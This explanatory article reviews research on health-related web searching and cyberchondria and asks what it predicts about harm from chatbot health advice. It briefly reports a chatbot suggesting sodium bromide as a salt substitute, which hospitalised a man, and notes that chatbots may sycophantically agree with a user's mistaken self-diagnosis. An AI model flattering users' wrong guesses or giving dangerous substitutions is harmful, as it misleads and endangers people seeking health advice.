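# What Research on Health Searches Predicts About Harm from Chatbot Health Advice

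## What do people ask, and how does a chatbot's reply differ from a page of search results?

For more than twenty years, people have typed symptoms, drug names and test results into search engines, and researchers have studied the effects. A search engine such as Google or Bing returns a results page, a ranked list of links with a short extract under each. Since ChatGPT came out in late 2022, people have taken many of the same questions to chatbots. A chatbot is a program that answers in conversation using a large language model (software trained on an enormous body of text to write fluent prose). OpenAI's ChatGPT is the best known; Microsoft's is called Copilot. Research on how chatbots affect health decisions is only a few years old, while the research on search engines is older and much larger. How well the older research predicts harm from chatbots depends on how similar using a chatbot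 is to using a search engine.

### Who asks, and what they ask

KFF (2026), a health policy organisation, polled 1,343 US adults in late February and early March. In the previous year, 32% had used an AI tool or chatbot for information or advice about their physical or mental health, while 68% had used a search engine and 80% had asked a health professional. These shares total well over 100%, so many people use several sources, and chatbots have so far added to the older sources more than they have replaced them.

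Other surveys give different numbers, mostly because they ask different questions. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, report a June Pew Research Center survey in which 34% of US adults said they ever use chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons. A quarter use them to find out what is causing symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. In May, KFF (2026) found that 29% of adults consult AI for health at least monthly, up from 17% in June 2024. In July, YouGov asked Americans where they had turned first for health information in the past three months, and 24% named a search engine and 8% an AI tool. In Britain, Flashman (2026), in *The weakest link in AI health advice is the patient–AI model conversation*, reports a recurring theme from patient-safety workshops, that patients now use AI where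 they once used Google. The American figures support a weaker claim, that chatbot use is growing fast but search is still more common.

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) reported in January that over 230 million people worldwide ask ChatGPT about health and wellness each week. By July, OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) put the figure at more than 300 million. Health care accounts for over 5% of all ChatGPT messages, according to Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026).

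Conversation records come closer to what people type than polls do, because polls depend on what people remember and are willing to admit. In *How people use Copilot for Health*, Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's chatbot from users worldwide in January 2026. The researchers, who work at Microsoft, left out business and school accounts. Software removed names and other identifying details, a language model briefly summarised each conversation, and a classifier sorted the conversations into 12 categories by purpose.

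General information was the largest category, at just over 40%. In nearly one conversation in five, people described their own symptoms, tried to understand their own test results or asked about managing a condition they had. *Health Check*, a shorter account of the same research by Tolmachev, Costa-Gomes and Sounderajah, puts questions about symptoms and test results at 10.9% of the total. About a third of those concerned a new or unexpected symptom, 15% a recurring one, and 13% a laboratory or imaging result. The personal share is probably an undercount, because the classifier counts unclear cases as general information. For example, someone who asks about the side effects of metformin, a diabetes drug, may be taking it or may just be curious.

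One in seven of the conversations about symptoms and conditions concerned someone other than the user, often a child, an ageing parent or a partner. This can affect accuracy because the person typing cannot feel the pain and may not know when it began.

The mix of questions also varied by time of day, with symptoms taking a larger share at night. Emotional wellbeing accounted for 3.4% of health questions up to the end of the afternoon, 4.3% in the evening and 5.2% overnight. Tolmachev and colleagues suggest that the chatbot substitutes for doctors, pharmacists and friends at hours when they are hard to reach. This is plausible, but Costa-Gomes and colleagues also point out that low mood tends to peak in the evening anyway, when people have more time to dwell on things. We can't settle this from the records, which end with the conversation and don't show whether the user went on to see a doctor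 or got better.

### One headache, three kinds of answer

Suppose a man's head starts to hurt, and within a minute the pain is the worst he has ever had. Most bad headaches are migraines or tension headaches and pass. But one that becomes this severe so quickly can mean bleeding on the brain, and he should get emergency help at once. The speed of onset is the warning sign, and a person in pain may not think to mention it.

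If he types "really bad headache" into a search engine, the results page might offer a hospital's guide to types of headache, a migraine charity, an article about brain tumours and a forum thread. Each addresses headaches in general, so he has to choose which to open and work out which cause fits. If he had typed "sudden worst headache of my life", pages about haemorrhage would probably have come up much sooner.

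Above the links he may also find an AI summary, a short answer that a language model has written from web pages or from what it learned in training. Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans overall say they read AI search summaries* reports that 60% of US adults, and 72% of those under 30, said in a February 2026 survey that they ever read these summaries. He can read the summary without opening any links, but it still depends on the words he typed, so a vague query is likely to get a general answer with the warning signs somewhere inside it.

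With a chatbot he can write as much as he likes. He might add that he has stared at a screen all day and that migraines run in the family, and the reply will use those details. Costa-Gomes and colleagues identify this back-and-forth as the difference from search, since the user can add context, correct course and get a response that fits the situation. A good reply would ask how quickly the pain came on, because that is the most important fact and he hasn't mentioned it. If the chatbot doesn't ask, it may give him a fluent explanation of migraine, tailored to his evening but based on an incomplete account.

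| What the user has to do | Results page | AI summary | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word the question | Pick a few keywords; adding "sudden" can change which links appear | Pick the same few keywords | Describe the problem freely; a follow-up question may draw out what he omitted |
| Choose among sources | Decide which links to open and which to trust | Accept the system's selection, or scroll down and check | Accept the system's selection; a reply may show no sources at all |
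| Weigh likelihoods | Compare causes across pages that address everybody | Read a short list of causes, usually without odds for his case | Judge an opinion about his own case, with little beside it for comparison |
| Decide when to stop | Stop when satisfied, worried enough to act, or tired of clicking | Often stop after a paragraph | Stop of his own accord, since every new question gets a new reply |

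A chatbot sometimes leaves the user to weigh the possibilities, as a page of search results does, but within one reply instead of across ten links. In *CARE-BENCH*, Hua, Na and Ayubcha (2026) print a reply that ChatGPT gave in May 2026 to a user who felt dizzy and asked what to do. It first advised the user to sit or lie down, then to call an ambulance if the dizziness was new or severe or came with any of more than a dozen signs, such as a severe headache. A list of common and mostly milder causes followed, and the questions that would have told these possibilities apart came last. The medical content was relevant, but a dizzy person would have struggled to find the next step in it. Hua and colleagues argue that the right response was simply to ask for the missing facts, with a brief precaution. They also tested 11 language models on staged patient messages. When the correct move was to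 ask for more information, only about a third of the replies did so, even after the models were instructed to be brief, safe and focused on action.

The three kinds of answer are also merging. Search engines now write summaries, and many chatbots search the web before they reply. Microsoft, which owns Bing and Copilot, counts health questions across its consumer products as a single total, more than 50 million a day.

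Several companies have launched chatbots specifically for health. OpenAI opened ChatGPT Health to a small group of users on January 7, 2026, as a separate space where people can connect medical records and data from fitness apps, so that a reply about a cholesterol result can refer to earlier ones. The company described it as a support for medical care and "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". A wider US release followed on July 23. More than 70% of the early users' health conversations had taken place outside the dedicated space, so OpenAI now lets ChatGPT draw on the connected records in any conversation, if the user permits it. People also ask about their health during conversations about other things, and a safeguard that works only inside a health product would miss most of their health questions.

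### Diagnosis, triage and the harms at issue

Diagnosis means working out which condition explains a set of symptoms, and it is usually called self-diagnosis when a layperson does it. Triage means deciding how urgently someone needs care and where to get it, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Under-triage is advice or a choice that is less urgent than the case requires, and over-triage is advice or a choice that is more urgent.

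A person can get the diagnosis wrong and the triage right, or the reverse. The man with the headache might wrongly suspect meningitis but rightly go straight to an emergency department, or he might correctly suspect a bleed but wait to see how he feels in the morning. Reducing one type of triage error also tends to increase the other. A tool that sent everybody to hospital would never under-triage anyone, but it would fill emergency departments with people who did not need them, and Hua and colleagues cite research that links such crowding to delays and worse outcomes for patients. Judging a tool's triage therefore requires both error rates, and an early test of ChatGPT Health found many errors of both types.

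Triage errors lead to late or needless care, but searchers and chatbot users may also be harmed in other ways. Since the search era, researchers have studied cyberchondria, the unfounded growth of worry about common symptoms through reading about them online. People can also settle on a wrong self-diagnosis, or come to believe something false about a vaccine or a cure. In May, 44% of US adults told KFF they were not confident they could tell true health information from false when it came from a chatbot. Some people treat themselves in harmful ways. Alberta Doctors' Digest describes a man who ended up in hospital with hallucinations after taking sodium bromide, which he had bought online because ChatGPT suggested it as a substitute for table salt.

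A case like that proves that the harm can happen, but not how often. West Health (2026), working with the polling company Gallup, surveyed more than 5,500 US adults in late 2025 and found that one in four had used AI for health information or advice. Gallup reports that 14% of recent users said the advice had led them to skip a visit to a health care provider in the past 30 days. Some of those visits may have been unnecessary, in which case skipping them was a benefit, but the survey cannot distinguish them from any that were needed.

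Chatbots also have benefits. *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, from the American Academy of Family Physicians, is critical of chatbots as judges of urgency but accepts that they can help translate medical jargon, summarise test results and prepare questions for an appointment. In KFF's earlier poll, 58% of those who had used AI for physical health advice later followed up with a doctor or other provider.

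Most of the research measures judgments about vignettes, short written cases with an agreed correct answer, rather than measuring harm or benefit directly. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, for example, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain one of ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to a bleed on the brain. Participants did no better with a chatbot than with sources they chose themselves.

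Researchers use vignettes for practical reasons. Serious outcomes are rare, so studying them directly would take a huge number of participants, and researchers cannot randomly assign people to have a haemorrhage. But someone reading about a stranger's headache is neither frightened nor in pain. The vignette also includes the speed of onset, which a real patient might leave out, and that would make people and tools look better than they are. On the other hand, a participant with nothing at stake may try less hard than a patient would. The bias could run either way, and a percentage from a vignette study does not measure the percentage of patients harmed.

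### Which search findings should carry over

Whether a finding from the older research applies to chatbots depends on what caused it. If the cause lies in the person, the finding should carry over, because the same people now use chatbots. People describe symptoms poorly. They also anchor, which means they stick with a first judgment or an early detail when later information should change their minds. A man who has decided that he has a migraine will ask about migraine whether he uses a search engine or a chatbot. Some people bring a lasting fear of illness to whatever they read.

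Motives that stem from poor access to care should also carry over from search to chatbots. Among people who had used AI for health, 19% told KFF that the cost of seeing a provider was a major reason, and 18% said the same of having no regular provider or being unable to get an appointment. The second figure was 38% among users under 30. When KFF later asked people why they used social media for health information, 17% gave lack of a regular provider or the cost of one as a major reason. Since social media and chatbots have little in common as sources, the similar figures suggest that this motive comes from people's circumstances rather than the medium they use.

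A finding about search may not apply to chatbots if it was caused by something about the results page, such as the order of the links, the number of competing links, or the alarming pages among them. For example, if searching made people anxious mainly because articles on brain tumours ranked high for "headache", a chatbot that calls a tumour unlikely and explains why might cause less worry than search did. But if the anxiety came mainly from a habit of checking again and again, a chatbot gives an anxious person one more place to check, and it answers every time.

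This test is rough. A finding can have causes of both kinds, and few of the older studies tried to separate them. A chatbot that searches the web reads some of the same pages in much the same order, so its reply can repeat a fault of the results page without showing the user the ranking that produced it. The chatbot may also change how the person behaves. It can ask for details the person left out, which would reduce a problem that search could not address, or it can agree with a mistaken guess (sycophancy) and make the problem worse. Some harms that arise in the conversation itself may have no counterpart in search, so their absence from the search research isn't evidence that chatbots are safe.

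Kikuchi and colleagues found that people who use chatbots for health are more likely than other Americans to be under 50, to hold a four-year degree and to have high incomes. Of the adults who are more excited than concerned about AI, 60% use chatbots for health, compared with 21% of those who are more concerned than excited. If chatbot users made better decisions than searchers, the cause could be the tool or its users' education and money. The gap between the groups may be narrowing, since NORC's *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps* reports the biggest increases among first-time users and adults aged 45 and over. Until it closes, a trial that randomly assigns people to a tool is much better evidence than a comparison of people who chose their own.

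## Does searching for symptoms make people anxious?

*Cyberchondria and complexity* (2026) reports that the media popularised the word "cyberchondria" around 2001. Ryen White and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research published the first large study, as a report in 2008 and a journal article in 2009. In *Cyberchondria*, they counted how often web pages link common symptoms to serious illnesses, examined search records to see what people did after searching for a symptom, and ran a survey.

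### What web pages link to a headache

White and Horvitz collected 40 million web pages from a human-edited directory. They took three symptoms, chose two harmless causes and one serious cause for each, and counted how often pages mentioned the symptom together with each cause. They excluded mentions with a negation within five words of the symptom. Then they searched for each symptom alone on Microsoft's general search engine and on MSN Health and Fitness, a specialist health site, and made the same count on the top ten results from each.

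| Symptom | Cause | Web crawl | Search results | Specialist health site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headache | Caffeine withdrawal | .29 | .26 | .25 |
| Headache | Tension | .68 | .48 | .75 |
| Headache | Brain tumour | .03 | .26 | .00 |
| Muscle twitches | Benign fasciculation (harmless twitching) | .53 | .12 | .34 |
| Muscle twitches | Muscle strain | .40 | .38 | .66 |
| Muscle twitches | ALS (a fatal disease of the motor nerves) | .07 | .50 | .00 |
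| Chest pain | Indigestion | .28 | .35 | .38 |
| Chest pain | Heartburn | .57 | .28 | .52 |
| Chest pain | Heart attack | .15 | .37 | .10 |

The three figures for each symptom add up to 1, so they are best read as shares of mentions among the three causes tested. In the general search results, brain tumours had as large a share as caffeine withdrawal, and ALS had half the mentions for muscle twitches.

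A reader who takes these shares for odds will go badly wrong. The chance that a person with a headache has a brain tumour depends on how common tumours are, how often they cause headaches, and how common headaches are:

P(tumour given headache) = P(headache given tumour) × P(tumour) ÷ P(headache)

White and Horvitz cite a US incidence of nearly 12 brain tumours per 100,000 people per year. If all 12 of those people get headaches, and only half of the 100,000 have any headache that year, which is surely too low, then about 1 in 4,000 people with headaches has a tumour. The .26 from the search results is roughly a thousand times too high, and the .03 from the web crawl is more than a hundred times too high. People who are worried enough to search may have worse headaches than average, so their true odds may be somewhat higher, but nowhere near a hundred times higher.

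The count is so far off because it measures what people write about. Writers have good reason to write more about tumours than about coffee, since missing a tumour is much worse. Readers then make two mistakes. One is base-rate neglect, which means ignoring how rare a condition is. The other is availability bias, which means judging something likely because examples come easily to mind, as they will after five pages about tumours.

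A page's rank in the search results is misleading for a similar reason. A search engine orders pages by how well they seem to match the query, and it may use past clicks as a guide. White and Horvitz suggested that frightened people click on frightening pages, which pushes those pages up the list for everyone else. They did not measure this effect, but *Web Use for Symptom Appraisal of Physical Health Conditions* (Mueller, Jay and colleagues, 2017), a review of 32 studies, describes later work by White and Horvitz that supports the first part of their suggestion. People who searched for symptoms hovered longer over result captions that mentioned serious illnesses, and clicked on them more often, than they did with captions about harmless causes.

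Many people assume that an illness ranked higher in search results is more likely. In the survey of 515 Microsoft employees, 23.5% said they always or often made this assumption, and only 22.3% said they never did.

The search column is based on only ten pages per symptom, from one search engine at one time, so the exact figures deserve little weight. *The Presentation of Health-Related Search Results* (Lauckner and Hsieh, 2013) gives some support to the general pattern. In the real search results it examined, all of the first ten for "chest pain" mentioned heart attacks, and eight of the first ten for "abdominal pain" mentioned appendicitis, which about 7% of Americans get in their lifetime.

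A good results page may still mention the serious cause. The specialist site's .00 for brain tumours is closer to the truth than .26, but a site that listed only tension and caffeine as causes would also reassure the few people who need a scan. The case for a warning is even stronger with chest pain, because early treatment can save a life. But the searcher has no way to tell whether the warning applies to him, and men who type "chest pain" can face very different risks. White and Horvitz cite yearly rates of first major cardiovascular events that range from 0.003 in men aged 35 to 44 to 0.074 in men aged 85 to 94, a 25-fold difference.

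### What searchers did next

Alarming pages matter only if people act on them or worry about them. White and Horvitz studied 11 months of records from people who had installed a Microsoft browser toolbar and agreed to share their data. The records covered searches on Google, Yahoo! and Microsoft's own engine. The researchers identified 8,732 people who had searched for at least one of 12 common symptoms, such as headache, fatigue or a rash.

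They then looked at each search session, which ended after 30 minutes without activity. They counted an escalation when a person searched for a symptom and later in the session searched for a serious illness linked to it, or added a word of grave concern, such as "severe" in "severe chest pain". If the later search named a common, harmless explanation, they called it a non-escalation. Of 11,158 sessions with a symptom, 593 (5.3%) escalated, 831 (7.4%) moved to a harmless explanation, and the rest showed no change.

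The often-repeated figure of 5.3% is too low, because the software could spot an illness only if it was on a short list for that symptom. When the researchers read 250 of the "no change" sessions by hand, they found escalations in 31.4% of them, and so put the true share of escalating sessions at about 33%. That may be too high, since it includes sessions in which the person named the illness before the symptom, or both in one query, and may already have been worried. Leaving those sessions out gives about 20%. The list of serious illnesses was also broad, with arthritis, asthma and irritable bowel syndrome alongside cancer and stroke, so not every escalation was to a terrifying illness.

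Escalating sessions averaged 25 queries and 29 pages, compared with 17 queries and 16 pages in sessions that moved to a harmless explanation. They also included a larger share of medical pages from .edu, .gov and .org sites, which White and Horvitz treated as trusted sources. So poor-quality pages are unlikely to be the whole problem, since a careful page on headaches will mention tumours too. It is less clear whether reading more made people escalate, because a worried person reads more and a longer session has more chances to include the name of a disease.

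People tended to do the same thing each time. Of the 700 people who escalated or moved to a harmless explanation at least once, 230 escalated and 491 moved to a harmless explanation, but only 21 did both. White and Horvitz took this as a sign that some people are predisposed to escalate. This evidence is weaker than it looks because these users averaged only 2.3 sessions that included a symptom, and a person with one such session could not have done both. Among people who escalated at least once, a statistical model based on their past medical searching explained only about a tenth of the variation in how often they did so.

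About 13% of the 8,732 people returned in a later session to the same symptom, illness or explanation. Repeat searches for serious illnesses were 19 days apart on average, and 65% of them were for cancer. White and Horvitz also looked for interruptions, in which someone who had escalated before began a session on another subject and then went back to the illness. They found these in 480 people (5.5%). Fewer than 20 people had interruptions in more than 15% of their sessions.

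All of this describes what people typed. White and Horvitz say they could not be certain that anyone was becoming more anxious, and they widened their definition of cyberchondria to include heightened attention to and interest in serious illness. A student writing an essay, a woman whose father has just been diagnosed with cancer and a man terrified by a twitching eyelid could all leave the same search record. The researchers also could not tell whether a worry was unfounded, because they did not know who turned out to be ill.

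### What searchers said they felt

The survey in White and Horvitz's *Experiences with Web Search on Medical Concerns and Self Diagnosis* (2009) measured anxiety more directly. They invited 5,000 randomly chosen Microsoft employees to take part, and 515 who searched for health information completed it. Of these, 38.5% said that searching had at some time made them more anxious about a condition they thought they had, and 50.3% said it had at some time made them less anxious. These were separate questions, so one person could say yes to both. Because both asked whether this had ever happened, the answers don't distinguish one bad evening in ten years from weekly distress. They therefore can't show the net effect of searching on anxiety, but they do show that searching doesn't always frighten people.

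The 198 people who had become more anxious mostly blamed the pages they opened. Nearly two thirds blamed mentions of serious explanations, 41% blamed words such as "fatal" or "grave", and 36% blamed pages for giving few or no harmless explanations. Only 11% blamed the order of the results, but people may not notice how order affects them, so this is poor evidence that it has no effect. Among people whom searching had calmed, 90% credited authoritative sources and 48% credited combining information from several sites. One respondent described first reading about a serious illness and then learning, after more searching, how unlikely it was.

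People prone to health anxiety fared worse. Of the 18 respondents who called themselves hypochondriacs, 67% had become more anxious from searching and 32% less anxious, compared with 38% and 51% of everyone else. The 14 people who always treated a search result's rank as a sign of how likely the illness was also reported more anxiety and less relief than the 115 who never did. These groups are tiny, and the whole sample was young, mostly male and unusually comfortable with computers. About one in ten of those invited took part, and people with strong experiences may have been more likely to respond.

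Mueller and colleagues got a different result when they surveyed patients at a stomach and bowel clinic in Canada. Among those who had searched before their appointment, 77% felt no change in anxiety, 21% felt more anxious and 2% felt less anxious. But the survey probably missed people whom a search had fully reassured, since they would have had little reason to go to the clinic.

### Changing the order of the results

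Only an experiment can show whether the layout of a results page affects the person reading it. Lauckner and Hsieh showed imitation Google pages, each with ten links, to 274 students whose average age was 20. The students saw one page for each of four symptoms: headache, chest pain, muscle twitches and abdominal pain. They imagined having the symptom and tried to work out its cause. A serious illness appeared in either three or seven of the ten results, at either the top or the bottom of the page. The text behind the links did not change. For instance, every page about brain tumours called them rare, so students who relied only on the text should have reached the same view whichever version they saw.

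On a seven-point scale, students rated the symptom's severity at 4.00 when the serious results came first and 3.66 when they came last. More frequent mentions of the serious illness raised the students' sense of being at risk of it from 3.17 to 3.32. The students opened about four links per page, roughly the number visible without scrolling, which may be why position mattered more than frequency.

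These effects are small, and the paper overstates them. Lauckner and Hsieh write that the placement of serious results accounted for 12% of the variance in severity and 14% of the variance in perceived risk. But their diagram gives .12 and .14 as standardised path coefficients, which measure the strength of a link rather than a share of variance. It also shows that all the predictors together explained 2% of the variance in severity and 3% in perceived risk.

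The link to fear is less direct. Students who thought a symptom more severe, or themselves more at risk, also said they felt more frightened, but the researchers had not assigned those beliefs at random. Students rated their fright at 3.16 out of 7 on average. The experiment compared one results page with another and had no group that didn't search, so we can't tell whether students would have been calmer without seeing a results page.

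### From a single search to a repeated pattern

Clinicians use the word cyberchondria more narrowly than White and Horvitz, who would count a single evening of searching that moved from "headache" to "brain tumour". In *Cyberchondria* (2013), Starcevic and Berle reserve the word for people who are already very anxious about their health, search excessively or repeatedly, and end up more frightened.

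Starcevic and Berle see this as a form of reassurance seeking. A woman who fears that a flutter in her chest means heart disease might search in the hope of reading that it is nothing. Most of what she finds is reassuring, but one page is not, and she can't tell which applies to her or which site to trust, so she searches again. If a page does calm her, she learns that searching brings relief, and she searches again when she feels the next flutter. Someone who wants to learn about a condition can stop once he has learned about it, but she has no natural place to stop because she wants certainty that she is well, which no web page can give her.

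Schenkel, Jungmann and colleagues (2021) reach a similar view in *Conceptualizations of Cyberchondria and Relations to the Anxiety Spectrum*, a review of 25 studies. They call cyberchondria a safety behaviour, meaning something a person does to ward off a feared outcome. Such behaviour tends to prolong the fear, because the person never learns that they would have been fine without it. Another account puts more weight on people's beliefs about their own thinking and searching.

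Researchers usually measure cyberchondria with the Cyberchondria Severity Scale, a questionnaire that McElroy and Shevlin published in 2014. It covers compulsion, distress, excessive searching and reassurance seeking, according to *Cyberchondria, Health Anxiety, and Sleep Quality* (2026). The original version also had questions on mistrust of doctors, but later studies found that these fitted poorly with the rest. A high score is not a diagnosis. No current classification of mental disorders recognises cyberchondria, and researchers still don't agree on a definition, according to Vasiliu and Ciobanu's *Diagnosis and therapeutic challenges in the exploration of cyberchondria* (2025).

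### What the correlations can and cannot show

*The relationships between health anxiety, online health information seeking, and cyberchondria* (McMullan, Berle and colleagues, 2018) pooled 20 studies with 7,373 participants. Health anxiety is a lasting tendency to fear having or getting a serious illness, whether or not one searches. Across ten of the studies, the correlation between health anxiety and how much people searched for health information was .34, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Across the other ten, the correlation between health anxiety and cyberchondria was .62.

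Part of the .62 correlation may come from overlap between the questionnaires. One includes questions about whether searching distresses people and the other covers worry about health, so their scores will tend to correlate. McMullan and colleagues raise this problem, but they add that studies have also found positive correlations between health anxiety and the parts of the searching scale that don't cover distress, so overlap is probably not the full explanation.

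The .34 correlation avoids most of that overlap and is more useful here. It means that health anxiety and searching share about 12% of their variation (.34 squared), so most differences in how much people search have other causes. The individual results ranged from .07 to .55, and the researchers could not explain why. Neither participants' average age nor study quality accounted for the differences.

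Neither number shows whether the anxiety or the searching came first. Anxiety may lead people to search, searching may make them anxious, or both. Illness could also produce the correlation even if searching does no harm, since a person with a new and painful symptom has good reason to worry and to look it up. Eighteen of the 20 studies measured anxiety and searching at a single point in time, so they can't rule out any of these explanations.

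It remains unsettled whether searching makes people anxious or anxiety makes people search, partly because few studies follow the same people for months or years. Lauckner and Hsieh cite one from 2010, by Bessière and colleagues, which linked using the internet for health purposes to later increases in depression. But depression is different from health anxiety, and people whose health is getting worse may both search more and become more depressed. White and Horvitz followed users for 11 months, but only through their searches.

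Recent papers have mostly refined the description of cyberchondria without settling whether searching makes people anxious. *Impact of Cyberchondria on Health and Quality of Life*, a review from December 2025, calls it an abnormal pattern of behaviour especially common in people with high health anxiety, and links it to information overload and mistaken beliefs about how search engines rank results. *Prevalence and Associated Factors of Cyberchondria*, a review from January 2026, likewise describes anxiety rising in people who are "predisposed to health worries". *Cyberchondria, Health Anxiety, and Sleep Quality* describes a loop in which anxiety leads to searching and searching to more anxiety, but it too collected data at a single point in time, so it cannot show a loop. *Rumination as a Mediator Between Intolerance of Uncertainty and Online Health Anxiety* (2026) cites a pooled correlation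 of .63 as a sign that cyberchondria is distinct from health anxiety, but two imperfect measures of much the same thing would also be expected to correlate about that strongly.

### No average rise, and a vulnerable minority

Experiments have mostly not found that searching for symptoms makes people anxious, though they should easily detect the effect if it occurred in most people. In a study described by Mueller and colleagues, Norr and colleagues randomly assigned 56 students to read websites about either symptoms or exercise and healthy eating. The groups did not differ in anxiety afterwards. Levine and Mehrotra, and Martin and colleagues, also found no average rise in anxiety in their experiments on self-diagnosis.

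An average change of zero can hide a large increase in anxiety among a few people. If 100 people search, and 90 become one point calmer while the other 10 become nine points more anxious, the average doesn't move, but a tenth of the group is much worse off. A small vulnerable group could therefore explain why clinicians see patients who become very distressed when they search, while experiments find no average effect. It could also produce much of the correlation in the surveys if its members scored far above everyone else on both anxiety and searching.

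Some of the evidence fits the idea that searching mainly harms a small group of people. *Online health research and health anxiety*, a narrative review, concludes that searching can relieve anxiety but can also become compulsive, and that health-anxious people report more distress afterwards. In the Microsoft survey, searching frightened self-described hypochondriacs more often than other respondents and calmed them less often. In the search records, heavy interruption affected fewer than 20 of 8,732 people. Norr's experiment would probably have missed such a group, because at the Microsoft survey's rate of 3.5%, only about two of the 56 students would have called themselves hypochondriacs.

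But a vulnerable minority can't account for all of the anxiety. Of the 198 Microsoft employees whom searching had made more anxious, only about 12 called themselves hypochondriacs. Searching probably gives many people an occasional brief fright, which other searches offset or a doctor relieves, while in a much smaller number the worry becomes self-reinforcing. Asking people whether they have "ever" felt more anxious doesn't distinguish between these two harms.

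The experiments also leave out repeated searching, which could cause lasting worry. Participants usually read once about symptoms they don't have, but a frightened person may search again the next night. Researchers can't easily reproduce that, and Lauckner and Hsieh warn that trying might be wrong because alarming results could harm people with real symptoms.

A rise in anxiety is also not always harmful. If the man with the sudden, terrible headache reads about bleeding on the brain and is frightened into calling an ambulance, the search was useful. To tell useful fear from needless fear, researchers would need to know what each person turned out to have and compare them with people who had the same symptoms but did not search. Mueller and colleagues found that the studies generally lacked both the diagnoses and the comparison group.

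### The page and the person

Two studies come closest to separating the effect of the page from the effect of who is reading it. In one, Lauckner and Hsieh randomly varied the page people saw, so the page must have caused the difference they found in perceived severity, which was about a third of a point on a seven-point scale.

*Interactions between Health Searchers and Search Engines* (Philipp and White, 2014) did roughly the reverse. It studied the records of 190,000 people who had searched for headaches, and used software to score how worrying each result was. It then compared people who had typed the same query and received the same results. Those who clicked on the more worrying pages had searched for 19% more serious conditions over the previous 30 days, a difference that the results page can't explain. Past searches are only a rough sign of worry, and some of these people may have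 been ill, but the finding suggests that worried people choose the more worrying links.

Philipp and White found much less evidence that search results affect what people search for next. Among people who had typed the same query, those who received more worrying results generally did not search differently afterwards. When the researchers compared only the most and least worrying tenths of the results pages, people who received the most worrying pages made 20% fewer searches for doctors, clinics and other care over the next hour. If alarming results led people to seek help, one would expect more of these searches. However, the results pages for any one query differed little, so the study could easily have missed a real effect.

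People's wording and search history are also linked to how worrying their results are. Searching for "terrible headache" brought up more worrying results than "bad headache". Among people who typed the same query, those who received the most worrying tenth of results pages had searched for 12% more serious conditions in the previous day than those who received the least worrying tenth. But for the most frequent queries, 92% of users saw the same top result.

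A search company can address the causes of anxiety that come from the page itself by putting common explanations first, stating how rare the serious ones are, and listing the signs that mean someone should go to hospital. A chatbot could do the same in its reply. But clearer information about the odds may not be enough for someone who searches to be certain that she is well, since "one in 4,000" still leaves some doubt.

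## Do people diagnose themselves better with a search engine?

In 2014 an advertising campaign in Belgium urged people to stop googling their symptoms. Such campaigns assume that searching leads to wrong self-diagnoses, bad decisions about care and needless worry. To test whether searching makes diagnoses and decisions worse, researchers need cases with a known answer. They can then compare people's answers before and after a search, or compare people who searched with people who didn't.

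### Five thousand people, before and after a search

*Assessment of Diagnosis and Triage in Validated Case Vignettes Among Nonphysicians* (Levine and Mehrotra, 2021) reports a study of 5,000 US adults conducted in April 2019. Each participant read one of 48 vignettes, all under 50 words long and in simple language. The vignettes were split equally among four levels of urgency: emergency, needing a doctor the same day, needing a doctor within a week, and needing only self-care. Participants imagined that a close relative had the symptoms, named the three most likely causes, chose a level of urgency, and rated their anxiety and confidence. They then searched the internet however they liked and answered again.

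Before searching, 49.8% of participants had the right diagnosis among their three guesses, and afterwards 54.0% did. Triage accuracy barely changed, from 74.5% to 74.1%. Average anxiety stayed at 3.3 on a five-point scale, in line with the other experiments on cyberchondria, and confidence stayed at 3.8. The researchers also gave the vignettes to 21 primary care doctors, who worked without the internet and got 95.7% of the diagnoses and 91.2% of the triage decisions right.

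The triage score is more lenient than it looks. Levine and Mehrotra found that doctors disagreed about which cases were emergencies and which could wait a few hours, so they counted "emergency" and "same day" as one answer, and "within a week" and "self-care" as another. A participant who said a relative having a heart attack should see a doctor within a day was therefore scored as correct, and choosing at random between the two combined answers would have scored 50% on average.

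*Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel, 2025), a later review, shows how much the scoring matters. It includes the same 5,000 people among its four studies of laypeople's triage, but the highest average it reports is 62.4%, so it must have used stricter scoring. Its highest figure for emergencies is 78.6%, compared with 87.0% under the lenient scoring. At least 8 in every 100 people with an emergency vignette would therefore have settled for a same-day appointment and still been counted as right under the lenient scoring.

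Participants searched for 12.1 minutes on average, which Levine and Mehrotra take as a sign of serious effort. But the margin of error around that average (10.7 to 13.5 minutes) implies a standard deviation of about 50 minutes. A few people probably left the survey open for hours, and most will have searched for much less than 12 minutes.

Experience of illness made more difference than searching did. After adjustment for other characteristics, people in poor health were 16 percentage points more likely to name the right diagnosis than people in excellent health, and women were 9 points more likely than men.

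### Who changed their minds

The 4.2-point gain in diagnosis is the net result of many people improving and a smaller number getting worse. The table's numbers for people who stayed right or stayed wrong are calculated from the published percentages.

| Before and after searching | Diagnosis | Triage |
|---|---|---|
| Right both times | about 2,220 | about 3,400 |
| Wrong, then right | 478 | 311 |
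| Right, then wrong | 268 | 329 |
| Wrong both times | about 2,030 | about 960 |

After searching, 210 more people out of 5,000 had the right diagnosis, or one in every 24. About one in five of those who started with a wrong diagnosis corrected it, and about one in nine of those who started with the right one abandoned it. For triage, 18 fewer people were right after searching, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about half the time. One person in eight still switched their answer between urgent and non-urgent care, with almost equal numbers switching to the right answer and to the wrong one.

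Levine and Mehrotra describe 85% of participants as anchored on their original diagnosis, but more than half of these people had been right to begin with and had no reason to change. The figure also seems to include people who swapped one wrong diagnosis for another, because the 746 people counted as changing are the 478 who went from wrong to right plus the 268 who went from right to wrong. Anchoring can only have harmed the roughly 2,030 people who were wrong both before and after searching, about 41% of the sample. The study doesn't show how many of them read the right answer and dismissed it, and how many never came across it.

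Perez, Kravitz and colleagues (2016), in *Characterizing internet health information seeking strategies by socioeconomic status*, recorded the screens of 78 young adults who had had trouble getting health care, and asked them to think aloud while they looked up symptoms of either flu or meningitis. The searches took about five minutes. Two thirds of the participants ended with the judgment they had started with, ten changed from a wrong answer to the right one, and three changed from the right answer to a wrong one.

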